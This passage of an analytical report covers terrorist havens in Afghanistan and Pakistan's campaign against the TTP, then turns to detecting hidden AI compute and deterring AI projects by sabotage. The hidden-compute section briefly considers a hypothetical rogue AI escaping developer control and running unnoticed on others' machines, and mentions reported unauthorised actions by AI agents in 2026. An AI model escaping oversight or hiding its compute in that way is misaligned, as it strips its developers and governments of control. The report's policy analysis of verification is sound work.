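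Outsiders can check some claims. UN and other officials recently looked into reports that al-Qaeda was returning to Tarnak Farms, bin Laden's old compound near Kandahar. The Washington Post examined satellite images and saw no sign of this. The images are decent evidence against a large camp, but a few men living in an existing building would look the same as any other household.

### ISIS-K

ISIS-K has the clearest record of attacks abroad of any group in Afghanistan, and the Taliban are fighting it. It has about 2,000 fighters. Its leaders are mostly Afghan Pashtuns, but many of its ordinary members come from Central Asia. In Arsenault and Bacon's terms, its haven is contested, because the host opposes the group but has not managed to remove it.

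On 3 January 2024 two suicide bombers killed more than 90 people in the Iranian city of Kerman, at a memorial for General Qassem Soleimani. On 22 March gunmen killed more than 140 at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. The UN Monitoring Team reports that the ISIS-K network behind both attacks planned them and arranged the money and supplies in Nimroz province in south-western Afghanistan. The network later tried to leave the country, and several governments broke it up by sharing intelligence. The Taliban refused to help, even though ISIS-K is their enemy and they have asked other countries for information and air support against it.

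ISIS-K does not need its recruits to come to Afghanistan. Two of its organisers reportedly enlisted about 600 volunteers, mostly from Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, and many had first joined religious chat groups online. Some travelled to Afghanistan, others stayed at home, and some went to Europe. None had a known background in terrorism, so border checks against a list of suspects would not have found them.

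The Taliban and Pakistan have killed or captured many ISIS-K commanders, and the group now carries out fewer attacks inside Afghanistan. But it killed a Taliban minister, Khalil Haqqani, in Kabul in December 2024, and a suicide bomber killed 32 people at a Shia mosque in Islamabad in February 2026. The Monitoring Team suspects that ISIS-K has infiltrated the Taliban extensively.

American intelligence was still good enough to detect both of the 2024 plots. The United States privately warned Iran before the Kerman attack, and two weeks before the Moscow attack its embassy there publicly warned Americans to avoid concerts. But neither Iran nor Russia prevented the attack on its soil, and the United States has not acknowledged any strike on the planners in Nimroz. It had more success working with Pakistan, which in early 2025 captured and handed over Mohammad Sharifullah, whom the Americans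 accused of helping to prepare the Kabul airport bombing.

### Why al-Qaeda has not attacked the West from Afghanistan

Nobody has publicly traced a major attack in the West since August 2021 to al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. In October 2021 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that al-Qaeda might regain the ability to attack abroad in one or two years. He was talking about capability, so the lack of an attack doesn't prove him wrong, but it still needs explaining.

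| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The Taliban restrain al-Qaeda | Orders or arrests that stopped a particular plot; more plots by members in Iran or Yemen than by those in Afghanistan |
| Al-Qaeda is too weak | Letters complaining of a lack of money or suitable men; attempts that fail through incompetence |
| Al-Qaeda prefers local wars for now | Letters in which its leaders turn down workable plans for attacks abroad |
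| It fears American strikes | More meetings and training whenever there are fewer drones overhead |
| Borders and police stop its operatives | Arrests in the West of people whom al-Qaeda trained in Afghanistan and sent |

ISIS-K is a useful comparison with al-Qaeda because it operates in the same country and faces the same American drones. It attacked Iran and Russia, so fear of American strikes was not enough to stop a determined group. But the Taliban do not restrain ISIS-K as they restrain al-Qaeda, their guest, and ISIS-K has many more men than al-Qaeda, so the comparison cannot show whether Taliban restraint or its own weakness held al-Qaeda back. It is also weak evidence about Western border controls, because Tajiks can enter Russia without a visa.

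There is some direct evidence that the Taliban restrain the groups they host. The February report to the UN Security Council describes concern that al-Qaeda's South Asian affiliate wants to attack abroad, probably without claiming responsibility, to avoid causing trouble for the Taliban. But this kind of restraint may only change who claims an attack. Officials also told the Post that the Taliban do not want to provoke another foreign intervention, which gives them a good reason to prevent attacks on the West. If so, American force may deter attacks mainly because the Taliban fear it, and the 2001 invasion could be a stronger deterrent than the drones.

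There is also good evidence that al-Qaeda is weak. In 2024 the Monitoring Team judged that it lacked the "capacity to conduct large-scale operations externally", according to Just Security's *Wake Up Call*, though by August 2026 the team called that capability unclear. Al-Qaeda's leader is probably in Iran, far from the camps. Its small membership is only limited evidence of weakness, because al-Qaeda had only about 400 men under arms in 2001 and used nineteen for its largest attack. It may also be less short of money than it was. In August the team traced JNIM's $50 million ransom to al-Qaeda's senior leaders, according to Generation Jihad's *The UN Monitoring Team’s latest report* (2026).

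Al-Qaeda may also have chosen to hold off on attacks abroad. It puts much of its effort in Afghanistan into training the TTP, and in April 2026 it publicly backed that group for the first time. But it still hopes to attack abroad, so if it is holding off, it has probably delayed those attacks rather than given them up.

Better policing has probably made attacks harder. Travel surveillance has made it riskier to send Western recruits to Afghan camps, and al-Qaeda and the Islamic State now encourage sympathisers to attack at home. But if police were the main obstacle, they should be catching teams that al-Qaeda trained in Afghanistan. Most plots in Europe and North America in the second half of 2025 were instead simple ones by people with little or no contact with groups abroad, according to the same February report. Policing can still explain the lack of such arrests if al-Qaeda never sends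 its operatives because it expects them to be caught.

A reduction in American drone surveillance provided a rough natural experiment in 2026. Officials told the Post that the United States had moved intelligence resources to Iran and other priorities. If fear of drones had been the main thing restraining al-Qaeda, this should have made it bolder. The Monitoring Team found al-Qaeda's strength unchanged in the six months to early June. That is weak evidence that fear of strikes was not the main restraint, because six months is a short time to plan an attack and al-Qaeda may not have known that surveillance had fallen.

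The most likely explanations for the lack of a major attack in the West by al-Qaeda in Afghanistan since 2021 are that the Taliban have restrained the group and that it is weak. The available evidence is not enough to tell which matters more. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, which the Taliban don't control, has not managed such an attack in that time either, which suggests that Taliban restraint is not the only reason. Bin Laden's letters eventually helped settle similar questions about the years after 2001, but American commandos had to enter his house to get them.

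## Pakistan's own attempt to deny a haven in Afghanistan

The Afghan Taliban restrain al-Qaeda, but they give far more freedom to the TTP, the Pakistani Taliban. Pakistan had sheltered the Afghan Taliban through their war with the Americans and hoped for a friendly government in Kabul when they won. Instead, they would not give up a group attacking Pakistan, just as they would not give up al-Qaeda when it was attacking the United States before 2001. Pakistan has tried talks, mass expulsions, border closures and bombing, but the TTP's attacks have increased.

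### The TTP and its hosts

The TTP wants to overthrow the Pakistani state and impose its own version of Islamic law. In 2023, UN monitors reported that the Taliban's victory in 2021 had encouraged the TTP to try to regain territory in Pakistan, according to Dawn's *‘TTP looking to merge with Al Qaeda to expand influence’*. The monitors thought it lacked the capability, because it held no territory and had little popular support in the tribal areas. The TTP mostly attacks soldiers, police and government buildings, and in January 2025 it added army-owned businesses to its targets. That December it announced a drone unit called the "Air Force". GNET (2026), a research network that studies how extremists use technology, reports that militants carried out more than 100 drone attacks in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa in the first half of 2026, killing at least 29 members of the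 security forces.

Many TTP members sheltered the Afghan Taliban or fought beside them, and the TTP's leader, Noor Wali Mehsud, has sworn loyalty to the Taliban's supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada. According to Dawn, UN monitors wrote in 2024 that the Taliban did not see the TTP as a terrorist group and owed it a significant debt. In mid-2023 the Taliban's intelligence service helped set up three guesthouses in Kabul for TTP leaders. It also gave senior figures weapons permits and passes that protected them from arrest, according to Amu TV's *TTP remains largest terrorist group in Afghanistan, UN report says*. One government told the UN Monitoring Team that Mehsud's family received about $43,000 a month.

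The team estimates that the TTP has around 6,000 fighters, with bases in five eastern provinces. It estimated 6,000 to 6,500 in 2024, and gave the same range in 2020 for the TTP and a splinter group together, according to Newsweek Pakistan's *Report notes growing presence of ISIL-K in Afghanistan*. The TTP became far more active over those years, so either each fighter is doing more or governments are repeating an old guess.

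### Talks, expulsions and a closed border

The Taliban first hosted talks between Pakistan and the TTP. These produced several ceasefires, but the TTP called off the longest one in November 2022.

In October 2023 Pakistan ordered Afghans without papers to leave. Over the next two years more than 4.5 million Afghans were forced back, mostly by Pakistan and Iran, increasing Afghanistan's population by roughly 10%. By September 2026 a UN envoy put all returns since 2023 at 6.5 million (ABC Color, *La ONU alerta de que las políticas talibanas socavan la estabilidad*, 2026). Families in Afghanistan lost the money that expelled relatives had been sending home. But the UN Monitoring Team writes that the Taliban do not seek popular support or consent, so they may feel little pressure from the hardship of ordinary Afghans. Iran had its own reasons for expelling people, and nobody can separate the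 effect of Pakistan's expulsions from that of Iran's.

Pakistan bombed Afghanistan in April 2022 and again in March and December 2024. The first large clash came in October 2025. On 7 October the TTP killed 11 soldiers in an ambush in Kurram, a border district. Pakistan reportedly carried out air strikes on 9 and 10 October, including one aimed at Mehsud in Kabul. The Taliban claimed the noise over Kabul was a sonic boom, and an audio message attributed to Mehsud soon appeared as proof that he was alive. Taliban forces then attacked Pakistani border posts. Qatar and Turkey arranged a ceasefire, but later talks in Istanbul failed.

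Pakistan closed the border crossings during the fighting. The UN Monitoring Team cites an estimate that the closure costs the Afghan economy about $1 million a day, or roughly $30 million a month. The Taliban government collected about $349 million in revenue in October 2025, 12% more than a year earlier. Judging by these figures, the government does not seem about to run out of money, although the estimate covers losses to traders rather than to the treasury, and the closure had only just begun in October.

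The Taliban have also looked for trade elsewhere, while Pakistan's exporters have lost a nearby market. In March 2026 Uzbekistan agreed to abolish tariffs on 14 types of goods, and a delegation from one Uzbek region signed deals worth an estimated $514 million, according to the United Nations' *The situation in Afghanistan and its implications for international peace and security* (2026).

### The fighting of 2026

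On 6 February 2026 ISIS-K bombed a Shia mosque in Islamabad, and ten days later a car bomb claimed by the TTP killed 11 security personnel and a child in Bajaur. Pakistan bombed two Afghan provinces on 21 and 22 February. On 26 February the Taliban attacked border posts, claimed to have captured some, and reportedly sent drones against military sites inside Pakistan. The same day Pakistan began Operation Ghazab lil-Haq, or "Righteous Fury", against bases and weapons depots in Kabul, Kandahar and several provinces. These strikes hit the Taliban's own army, unlike the American missile strikes of 1998.

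On 16 March an air strike hit a drug rehabilitation hospital in Kabul, killing at least 269 people, most of them patients. Pakistan told UNAMA that its actions that night had been "directed solely against terrorist and military infrastructure". The strike accounts for nearly three quarters of the civilian deaths UNAMA recorded between late January and the end of March.

The two sides announced a pause for the Eid holiday in March, and China hosted talks in Urumqi in April. Pakistan wanted "written and verifiable assurances" that nobody would use Afghan territory to attack it. Shelling and air strikes continued.

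| Episode | Pakistan's account | The Taliban's account | UNAMA's count of civilians in Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clashes of October 2025 | 23 soldiers and more than 200 Taliban and allied fighters killed | 58 Pakistani soldiers and 9 Taliban killed | 37 killed, 425 wounded in about a week |
| 26 January–31 March 2026 | Strikes aimed at militants and military sites | Pakistan attacked civilians | 372 killed, 392 wounded |
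| Shelling of Kunar, 27 April | Reports of civilian casualties are false | Pakistan targeted civilians | 7 killed, 81 wounded |
| Air strikes, June | 26 militants killed | 13 civilians killed, 11 of them children | |
| Air strikes, 1 October | 22 militants killed | 9 women and children killed | |

The claims about June come from The Pioneer's *Pakistan confirms Air Strikes on alleged TTP hideouts in Afghanistan* (2026), and those about October from *Taliban say Pakistani airstrikes in Afghanistan kill 9 civilians* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Pakistan also said it killed 28 militants in September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Pakistan Says Airstrikes in Afghanistan Kill 28 Militants* (2026). Each side reports the deaths that suit it, but both governments' figures for a strike can be partly true because TTP fighters often live with their families.

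By September, UNAMA had recorded more than 1,100 civilians killed or wounded in Afghanistan in 2026, according to VOA's *Pakistan defends attacks on Afghanistan, denies civilian casualties* (2026). Pakistan said attacks in Pakistan had caused more than 3,500 casualties that year. It calls its strikes self-defence, and the US State Department has backed its right to defend itself against terrorists. Ismail Khan, an editor at Dawn, told VOA the border was closed, trade had stopped and neither side was ready to negotiate.

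On 17 October Pakistan struck two Taliban positions near Kurram. Afghan troops had fired across the border to help militants enter Pakistan, according to security reports cited in BOL News' *Pakistan Army strikes Afghan Taliban posts after infiltration attempt* (2026). In mid-November Pakistan's army said it had killed 74 militants in ten days on its own side of the border, 31 of them in Balochistan, where it is also fighting separatists (Report, *Pakistan's army says it killed 74 militants in raids on their hideouts*, 2026).

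### Attacks before and after the pressure

The highest figure for TTP attacks is more than 3,500 in 2025, over 2,100 of them in the second half of the year. Dawn's *TTP may morph into ‘extra-regional threat’* (2026) gives this figure for attacks "attributed to" the TTP but does not say who counted them. A total that high probably comes from the group's own claims. Late in 2025, the UN Monitoring Team cited estimates of just over 600 attacks so far that year.

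An armed group's claims about its attacks are unreliable because it wants to impress recruits and donors. It can count a few shots at a checkpoint as an attack, and reporters can rarely get there to check. It can also hide its own attacks by letting another group claim them. Ittihad-ul-Mujahideen Pakistan, a new group, claimed more than 150 attacks in 2025, and the UN team describes it as a front that lets members of the TTP and al-Qaeda's South Asian affiliate deny responsibility.

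The Pakistan Institute for Conflict and Security Studies (PICSS), a private research organisation, counted 199 attacks by all militant groups in August 2026 and 225 in September, the third monthly rise in a row, BOL News reports. The figure of 2,100 attacks in six months would mean 350 a month by the TTP alone, over 50% more than PICSS counted for all groups combined in September. The higher total must therefore include many incidents that PICSS would not count, or that never happened.

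Independent counts nevertheless show that the violence has grown. ACLED found more TTP attacks in 2026 than in the same period of 2025, according to Khaama Press. This is the best available before-and-after comparison, because most of the 2025 period came before the October clashes and the border closure. PICSS counted 2,786 deaths from militant attacks and operations against militants in the first seven months of 2026, Arab News reports. Two thirds of the dead were militants. July was the deadliest month for Pakistan's security forces since 2023, with 112 killed.

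Killing militants in large numbers has not stopped the attacks either. The Pakistani security analyst Muhammad Amir Rana noted that 26 operations in July killed 205 militants but led to only five arrests, according to a press digest by ICPS (2026). He took the figures as a sign that Pakistan relies on lethal force and investigates poorly. With so few arrests, police have few militants to question about who sent them.

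Pakistan faced more attacks after a year of heavy pressure that was meant to reduce them. This does not prove that the pressure made things worse, because Pakistan bombs more when the TTP attacks more, and the increase might have been greater without the bombing.

### Why the Taliban have not given the TTP up

The UN Monitoring Team reported in December 2025 that some senior Taliban increasingly see the TTP as a liability that needlessly damages relations with Pakistan, while others still support it. The team thought the Taliban were unlikely to act against the group and might be unable to. It also called the TTP problem the greatest short-term threat to the stability of Taliban rule, so the leaders have a strong interest in solving it.

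The Taliban reportedly have 380,000 to 450,000 soldiers, police and intelligence officers, against about 6,000 TTP fighters, but those men might not obey an order to attack old comrades. If attacked, TTP fighters might also join ISIS-K, the Taliban's most dangerous enemy. The guesthouses and passes were partly meant to prevent this, and Amu TV reports that Mehsud is believed to stay in contact with ISIS-K. Al-Qaeda is far smaller than the TTP and much easier to control.

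Pakistan's bombing also made it harder for the Taliban to give in without looking weak. After the strikes of early 2026, the Taliban held public meetings around the country to praise national unity and their forces' response. These meetings are weak evidence of what Afghans thought, but they would have made a sudden expulsion of the TTP embarrassing.

The Taliban have made smaller concessions. According to Arab News, UN monitors learned in the first half of 2026 that the Taliban had moved about 2,000 TTP fighters and family members away from the border, and that Hibatullah had reportedly warned the group to stop attacking Pakistan or lose his support. The TTP ignored him and announced a new spring campaign in March.

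Pakistan's bombing may have prompted these steps, but the Taliban had taken similar ones before. They moved some TTP members inland in June 2023. In the summer of 2025 they moved TTP families from Kunar to Ghazni and Zabul, according to local sources cited in Afghanistan International's *Taliban Relocates TTP Families From Kunar To Ghazni & Zabul* (2025). Moving fighters inland lengthens their journey to Pakistan, but it also takes them out of range of Pakistani artillery. Mohr (2026), in a chapter published on the Austrian defence ministry's website, writes that the Taliban's approach to terrorist groups is widely judged insincere and ineffective. The Taliban still publicly deny hosting the TTP.

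### What Pakistan's position adds to the American case

| | United States, 1998 to September 2001 | Pakistan since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Missiles from distant ships | A border of about 1,600 miles |
| Trade | Little to cut off | Controls the route to Karachi, but loses sales too |
| Retaliation | Attacks by al-Qaeda | Attacks by the TTP, and shelling, raids and drones from the Taliban |
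| Threat to Taliban rule | None that they believed | Heavy bombing, but no sign of a plan to occupy |

Pakistan has now cut off trade on its own behalf, and the Taliban have put up with the loss for about a year. That weakens the case that the cutoff President Clinton suggested in 1999 would have worked. It might still have worked, because the Taliban were then close to war with Iran and had fewer other ways to import goods.

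Because Pakistan borders Afghanistan, it can strike there far more often than the Americans could, but it is also easier to hit. Its bombing hurts the Taliban without threatening to remove them from power, since after the American experience they have little reason to expect a Pakistani occupation.

The Taliban also had reason to doubt that complying would end the pressure. Pakistan cited the Islamabad mosque bombing as a reason for the February strikes, but ISIS-K, which the Taliban are already fighting, carried out that bombing. The Taliban could therefore evict every TTP member and still be bombed for an ISIS-K attack.

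Pakistan's experience therefore suggests that air strikes and economic pressure are unlikely to make a willing host expel a large armed ally. They may have achieved, at most, a private warning and the relocation of some fighters. This is only one case, and the Taliban leaders who regard the TTP as a liability may still prevail. If they do, the first convincing sign would be the arrest of TTP commanders in Kabul, which would be much harder to reverse than moving families to another province.

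## Finding hidden compute

Hidden compute means AI chips, and the facilities that run them, whose existence, location or use someone hides from those trying to monitor them. A government may one day have to search for it much as the Americans searched for al-Qaeda's camps and leaders.

Building an advanced AI system takes a large physical site. Developers train a model by running thousands of specialised chips together, often for months. The chips need a large power supply and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the site also needs cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that monitors account for the chips rather than electricity, which has many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up very little space.

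Researchers compare facilities in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly what 120,000 American homes use. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than land. They estimate the draw at about 150 megawatts, of which the chips use about 70 megawatts and servers and network switches use the rest. These estimates are in line with Colossus, the facility that the AI company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee, which has 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite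 Imagery*.

### A secret state project and a rogue AI

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems. They fear such systems could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction or escape human control. A government that held back while a rival continued in secret might fall behind, so it would want to check that the rival had stopped too. Teague and colleagues point out that even without an agreement, a government that hoped to deter a rival's project would need to know where it was.

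A rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside the control of its developers and of any government, would pose a different problem because it might run on machines whose owners did not know it was there. This scenario is hypothetical. Companies reported unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026, but they were still running those agents and could stop them.

In Arsenault and Bacon's terms for terrorist havens, a state with a secret project is a willing host, and outsiders have to find the site against its wishes. The owner of machines that a rogue AI was using would be an unwitting host and would probably remove the AI if told about it. Satellites wouldn't help, because the building would look the same as before. The owner would have to notice from its own records that the machines were doing work nobody had ordered.

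Baker and colleagues treat ruling out secret data centres as a separate task from accounting for everything that known data centres run. But they consider only activity that uses thousands of chips for months. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and Scher and Thiergart note that a personal laptop can run a small model. They suggest keeping a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, inside a few closely monitored data centres. That would have to happen before the weights got out, and they think it could take many years to develop security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing them.

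Most published detection estimates therefore concern a state's secret project.

### What gives a large site away

Analysts can follow construction in satellite images, which can expose misleading claims about a site, at least when its location is public. The Federation of American Scientists studied images of a planned 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that workers had not finished the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August.

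Once a site is running, analysts can learn more from its electrical and cooling equipment than from the main building. At Colossus, they could identify substations, gas turbines and rows of backup generators. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates a facility's power from its visible cooling equipment. Its estimates for Colossus ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the published figure but is too wide to determine how many chips are inside. The images also cannot show what kind of chips they are.

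Cooling equipment also helps distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but would probably have large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a small building would stand out.

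Electricity records can also help find a hidden data centre, because it draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most shops and offices use much less at night. Smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so a steady load can make a building suspect but cannot identify it as an AI facility.

A large cluster of chips also needs people to run and repair it. Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, and over 54 days unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times, about once every three hours. Technicians have to clean connections and replace failed parts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that AI researchers, cooling technicians and hardware vendors could reveal an undeclared site in interviews. It also proposes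 whistleblower programmes and monitoring of the black market in chips, including repair shops and smuggling networks.

### How detection changes with size

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, estimated what an outside observer could detect of hidden compute at different sizes. They rounded power use to one kilowatt per chip, somewhat less than the figures above.

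| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | What it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | Other large industrial sites |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment that satellites can usually pick out | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least this power, plus factories and mines |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Ordinary chillers | Hotels, hospitals, supermarkets and offices |
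| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with common air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses |

These estimates assume nobody is hiding the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice.

The methods a government can use also depend on access. It can photograph any country from a satellite without permission. Aircraft and drones get sharper pictures from better angles, but a state can close its airspace to them, and the states most able to build a large secret site are also the most able to keep aircraft out. Getting electricity records requires help from the utility company, which a hostile government could forbid. Ground sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

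The estimate that satellites can find data centres above 10 megawatts comes from a single test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres, and it found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods.

Recognising a data centre is also easier than searching a whole country for one. Suppose a country has 100,000 industrial buildings, one of which is a secret AI facility, and a program flags that facility along with 1% of the others. Analysts would have about 1,000 false leads to check. This example is invented, but it helps explain why the Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic. The federation studied sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 35,000 to 75,000 H100s, and still doubted that analysts could find them without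 knowing where to look.

### What chip records can rule out

A government that cannot find every building can still estimate how many chips are missing. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

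A million is their judgement, not a count, and the limit is loose. If the missing chips were all H100s, a million would make ten clusters of 100,000. Running them all at one site would take 1,300 to 1,500 megawatts, so power use and construction would probably reveal the site long before it held all the missing chips.

The limit also depends on treating a chip with a known owner as accounted for, even if its location is unknown. Epoch had located only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, partly because it looked only for large facilities. A company close to its government could appear in the ownership records and still keep some of its chips in an undisclosed building. A search for a secret state project therefore can't rule out all of the 15.7 million chips traced to an owner.

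Records are much more promising for chips not yet made. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that worked, they would need to search only for chips that had already left the factory when an agreement began.

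### How small a facility would matter

Proposals differ greatly on how small a facility governments should worry about. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 1,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would reach the limit in about 29 days. A site of that size draws about a megawatt, well below the level at which satellites can reliably detect it.

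Hidden compute gets harder to find over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as they did the year before. If both trends continued, a training run that needs 130 megawatts today would need about 27 megawatts next year and less than 6 the year after. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several data centres, so a monitor cannot assume that a project is all in one place.

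Developers with more chips also benefit from these trends and can use the same improvements to train something better, so a small secret project would not necessarily keep up with the most advanced developers. Governments that cared only about the most capable systems in the world could concentrate on large sites for much longer than governments that wanted to prevent a fixed level of capability from spreading.

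### Comparing the verification proposals

Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND, an American research institute, propose six largely independent "layers" of checking. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of many measures and estimate how long each would take to introduce. The table matches the six layers to the closest measures Scher and Thiergart rated.

| Layer | Main weakness | Feasibility | Time needed |
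|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Hackers have broken similar features before, and insecure chips may need replacing | High for chips that report a rough location | 2–4 years |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Sensors such as power meters | Unsolved technical problems | High | 1–3 years |
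| Whistleblowers | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | High | Under a year |
| Interviews with staff | People may lie without getting caught | High | Under a year |
| National intelligence | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | High for satellites, informants and financial records | Under a year |

Scher and Thiergart give satellite images a "high" rating as a way to find hidden data centres, but warn that the images probably cannot distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. A high rating means only that they know of no major technical obstacle, so the measure could still miss most hidden sites. They also have low confidence in most of their ratings, and they assume that governments care about AI as much as the United States cared about terrorism after September 11.

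The devices and sensors mostly check what known chips are doing, so they would reveal little about a building that no inspector had entered. Special chips that run only with permission would make a secret cluster useless, but inspectors would first have to find the chip factories and perhaps the older chips. Until then, finding secret sites would depend mainly on people and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers.

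A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching forbidden work in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared one. A state that knew this would build an undeclared data centre, and its chance of getting caught would be about 30%.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres, though they think looking for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues also trust cooperation more. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they argue that one state can learn the broad shape of another's investments in chips and power without the other's help, but cannot reliably learn what the chips are computing.

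### Camps, houses and data centres

A data centre with 100,000 H100s should be much easier to see than bin Laden was in his walled house, and it is also easier to see than most al-Qaeda camps were. It takes months to build, needs enough power for a city and cannot be moved. Bin Laden needed little more than food, ordinary utilities and a courier, and he could have moved in a night.

The advantage disappears as the site gets smaller. The house in Abbottabad had strange walls and no telephone line, but a building with a cluster of 100 chips might look like any other air-conditioned business. People could still give the site away, as bin Laden's courier gave away the house. Someone has to buy and repair the chips, and a former employee could report the site without knowing exactly what it was for.

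A government that found a data centre might still not know what it was being used for. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, and an AI facility could be doing permitted work. The CIA was similarly unsure about its targets when it fired at unidentified men in Pakistan. Inspectors could settle much of the doubt without force, but a state with something to hide may refuse to let them in.

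### Estimates without a test

None of these methods has been tested on a hidden AI facility. Clymer's program, Epoch's records and the studies of Ajman and Colossus all concern facilities that researchers already knew about or could find in public sources. They can show what an open data centre looks like, but not how many concealed ones a search would miss.

Without knowing how likely its search was to find a hidden facility, a government would not know how much an unsuccessful search should reassure it. Suppose it starts with a 10% suspicion that a rival has a secret facility. If its search had an 80% chance of finding one, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to about 2%. With a 20% chance, the suspicion falls only to about 8%. Both detection rates are invented, and the published research gives no good reason to choose one over the other.

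Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and exercises in which experts try to defeat proposed checks. A friendly government could have one team hide a real cluster and another team try to find it. But the result would depend on how hard the first team tried to hide it, and a rival state with billions of dollars might try much harder.

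## Destroying hidden compute and keeping it destroyed

A government that found a hidden AI facility would still have to stop the work there. It could ask the owner to switch the machines off, go to court, threaten the host, sabotage the site or bomb it. No government has publicly admitted attacking a data centre to stop an AI project, so arguments about force rely on analogies, exercises and a few strikes carried out for other reasons.

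### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The best-known proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state built superintelligence and kept control of it, rival states could be at its mercy, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore want to wreck the project in either case, and a state that expected this might never start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

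"Superintelligence Strategy" lists the possible attacks in order of escalation: spying, secret sabotage of a training run, open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, missile strikes, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. It calls missile strikes "likely unnecessary".

MAIM depends on both sides staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, to build them far from cities and to let rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They think burying a large data centre would be impractical anyway. Construction could take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still damage it.

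The proposal is most convincing for huge sites that everyone knows about. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centres, but the detection research supports this claim only for very large sites that nobody has tried to hide. Threatening large sites gives a state a reason to split its project among smaller ones, a form of displacement.

Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that training runs are unpredictable anyway, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a state that blames ordinary faults for the failure learns nothing about its rivals' resolve. To deter it, the saboteur has to reveal the attack, which invites retaliation and helps the victim repair the damage.

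Wildeford warns in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a race for superintelligence could cause confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be much less clear. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a training run can become dangerous without anyone outside noticing, so two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a project had reached that point.

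The first premise of the argument for deterrence by sabotage is roughly that China would see an American superintelligence as a decisive threat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives this premise about a 70% chance of being true. One reason for doubt is that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads might be enough to protect a country. Suppose the chances that the rival found the project in time, and that sabotage then stopped it, were also 70% each. The chance of all three would be only about 34%. The last two figures are invented, to illustrate that deterrence by sabotage needs several uncertain things to go right together.

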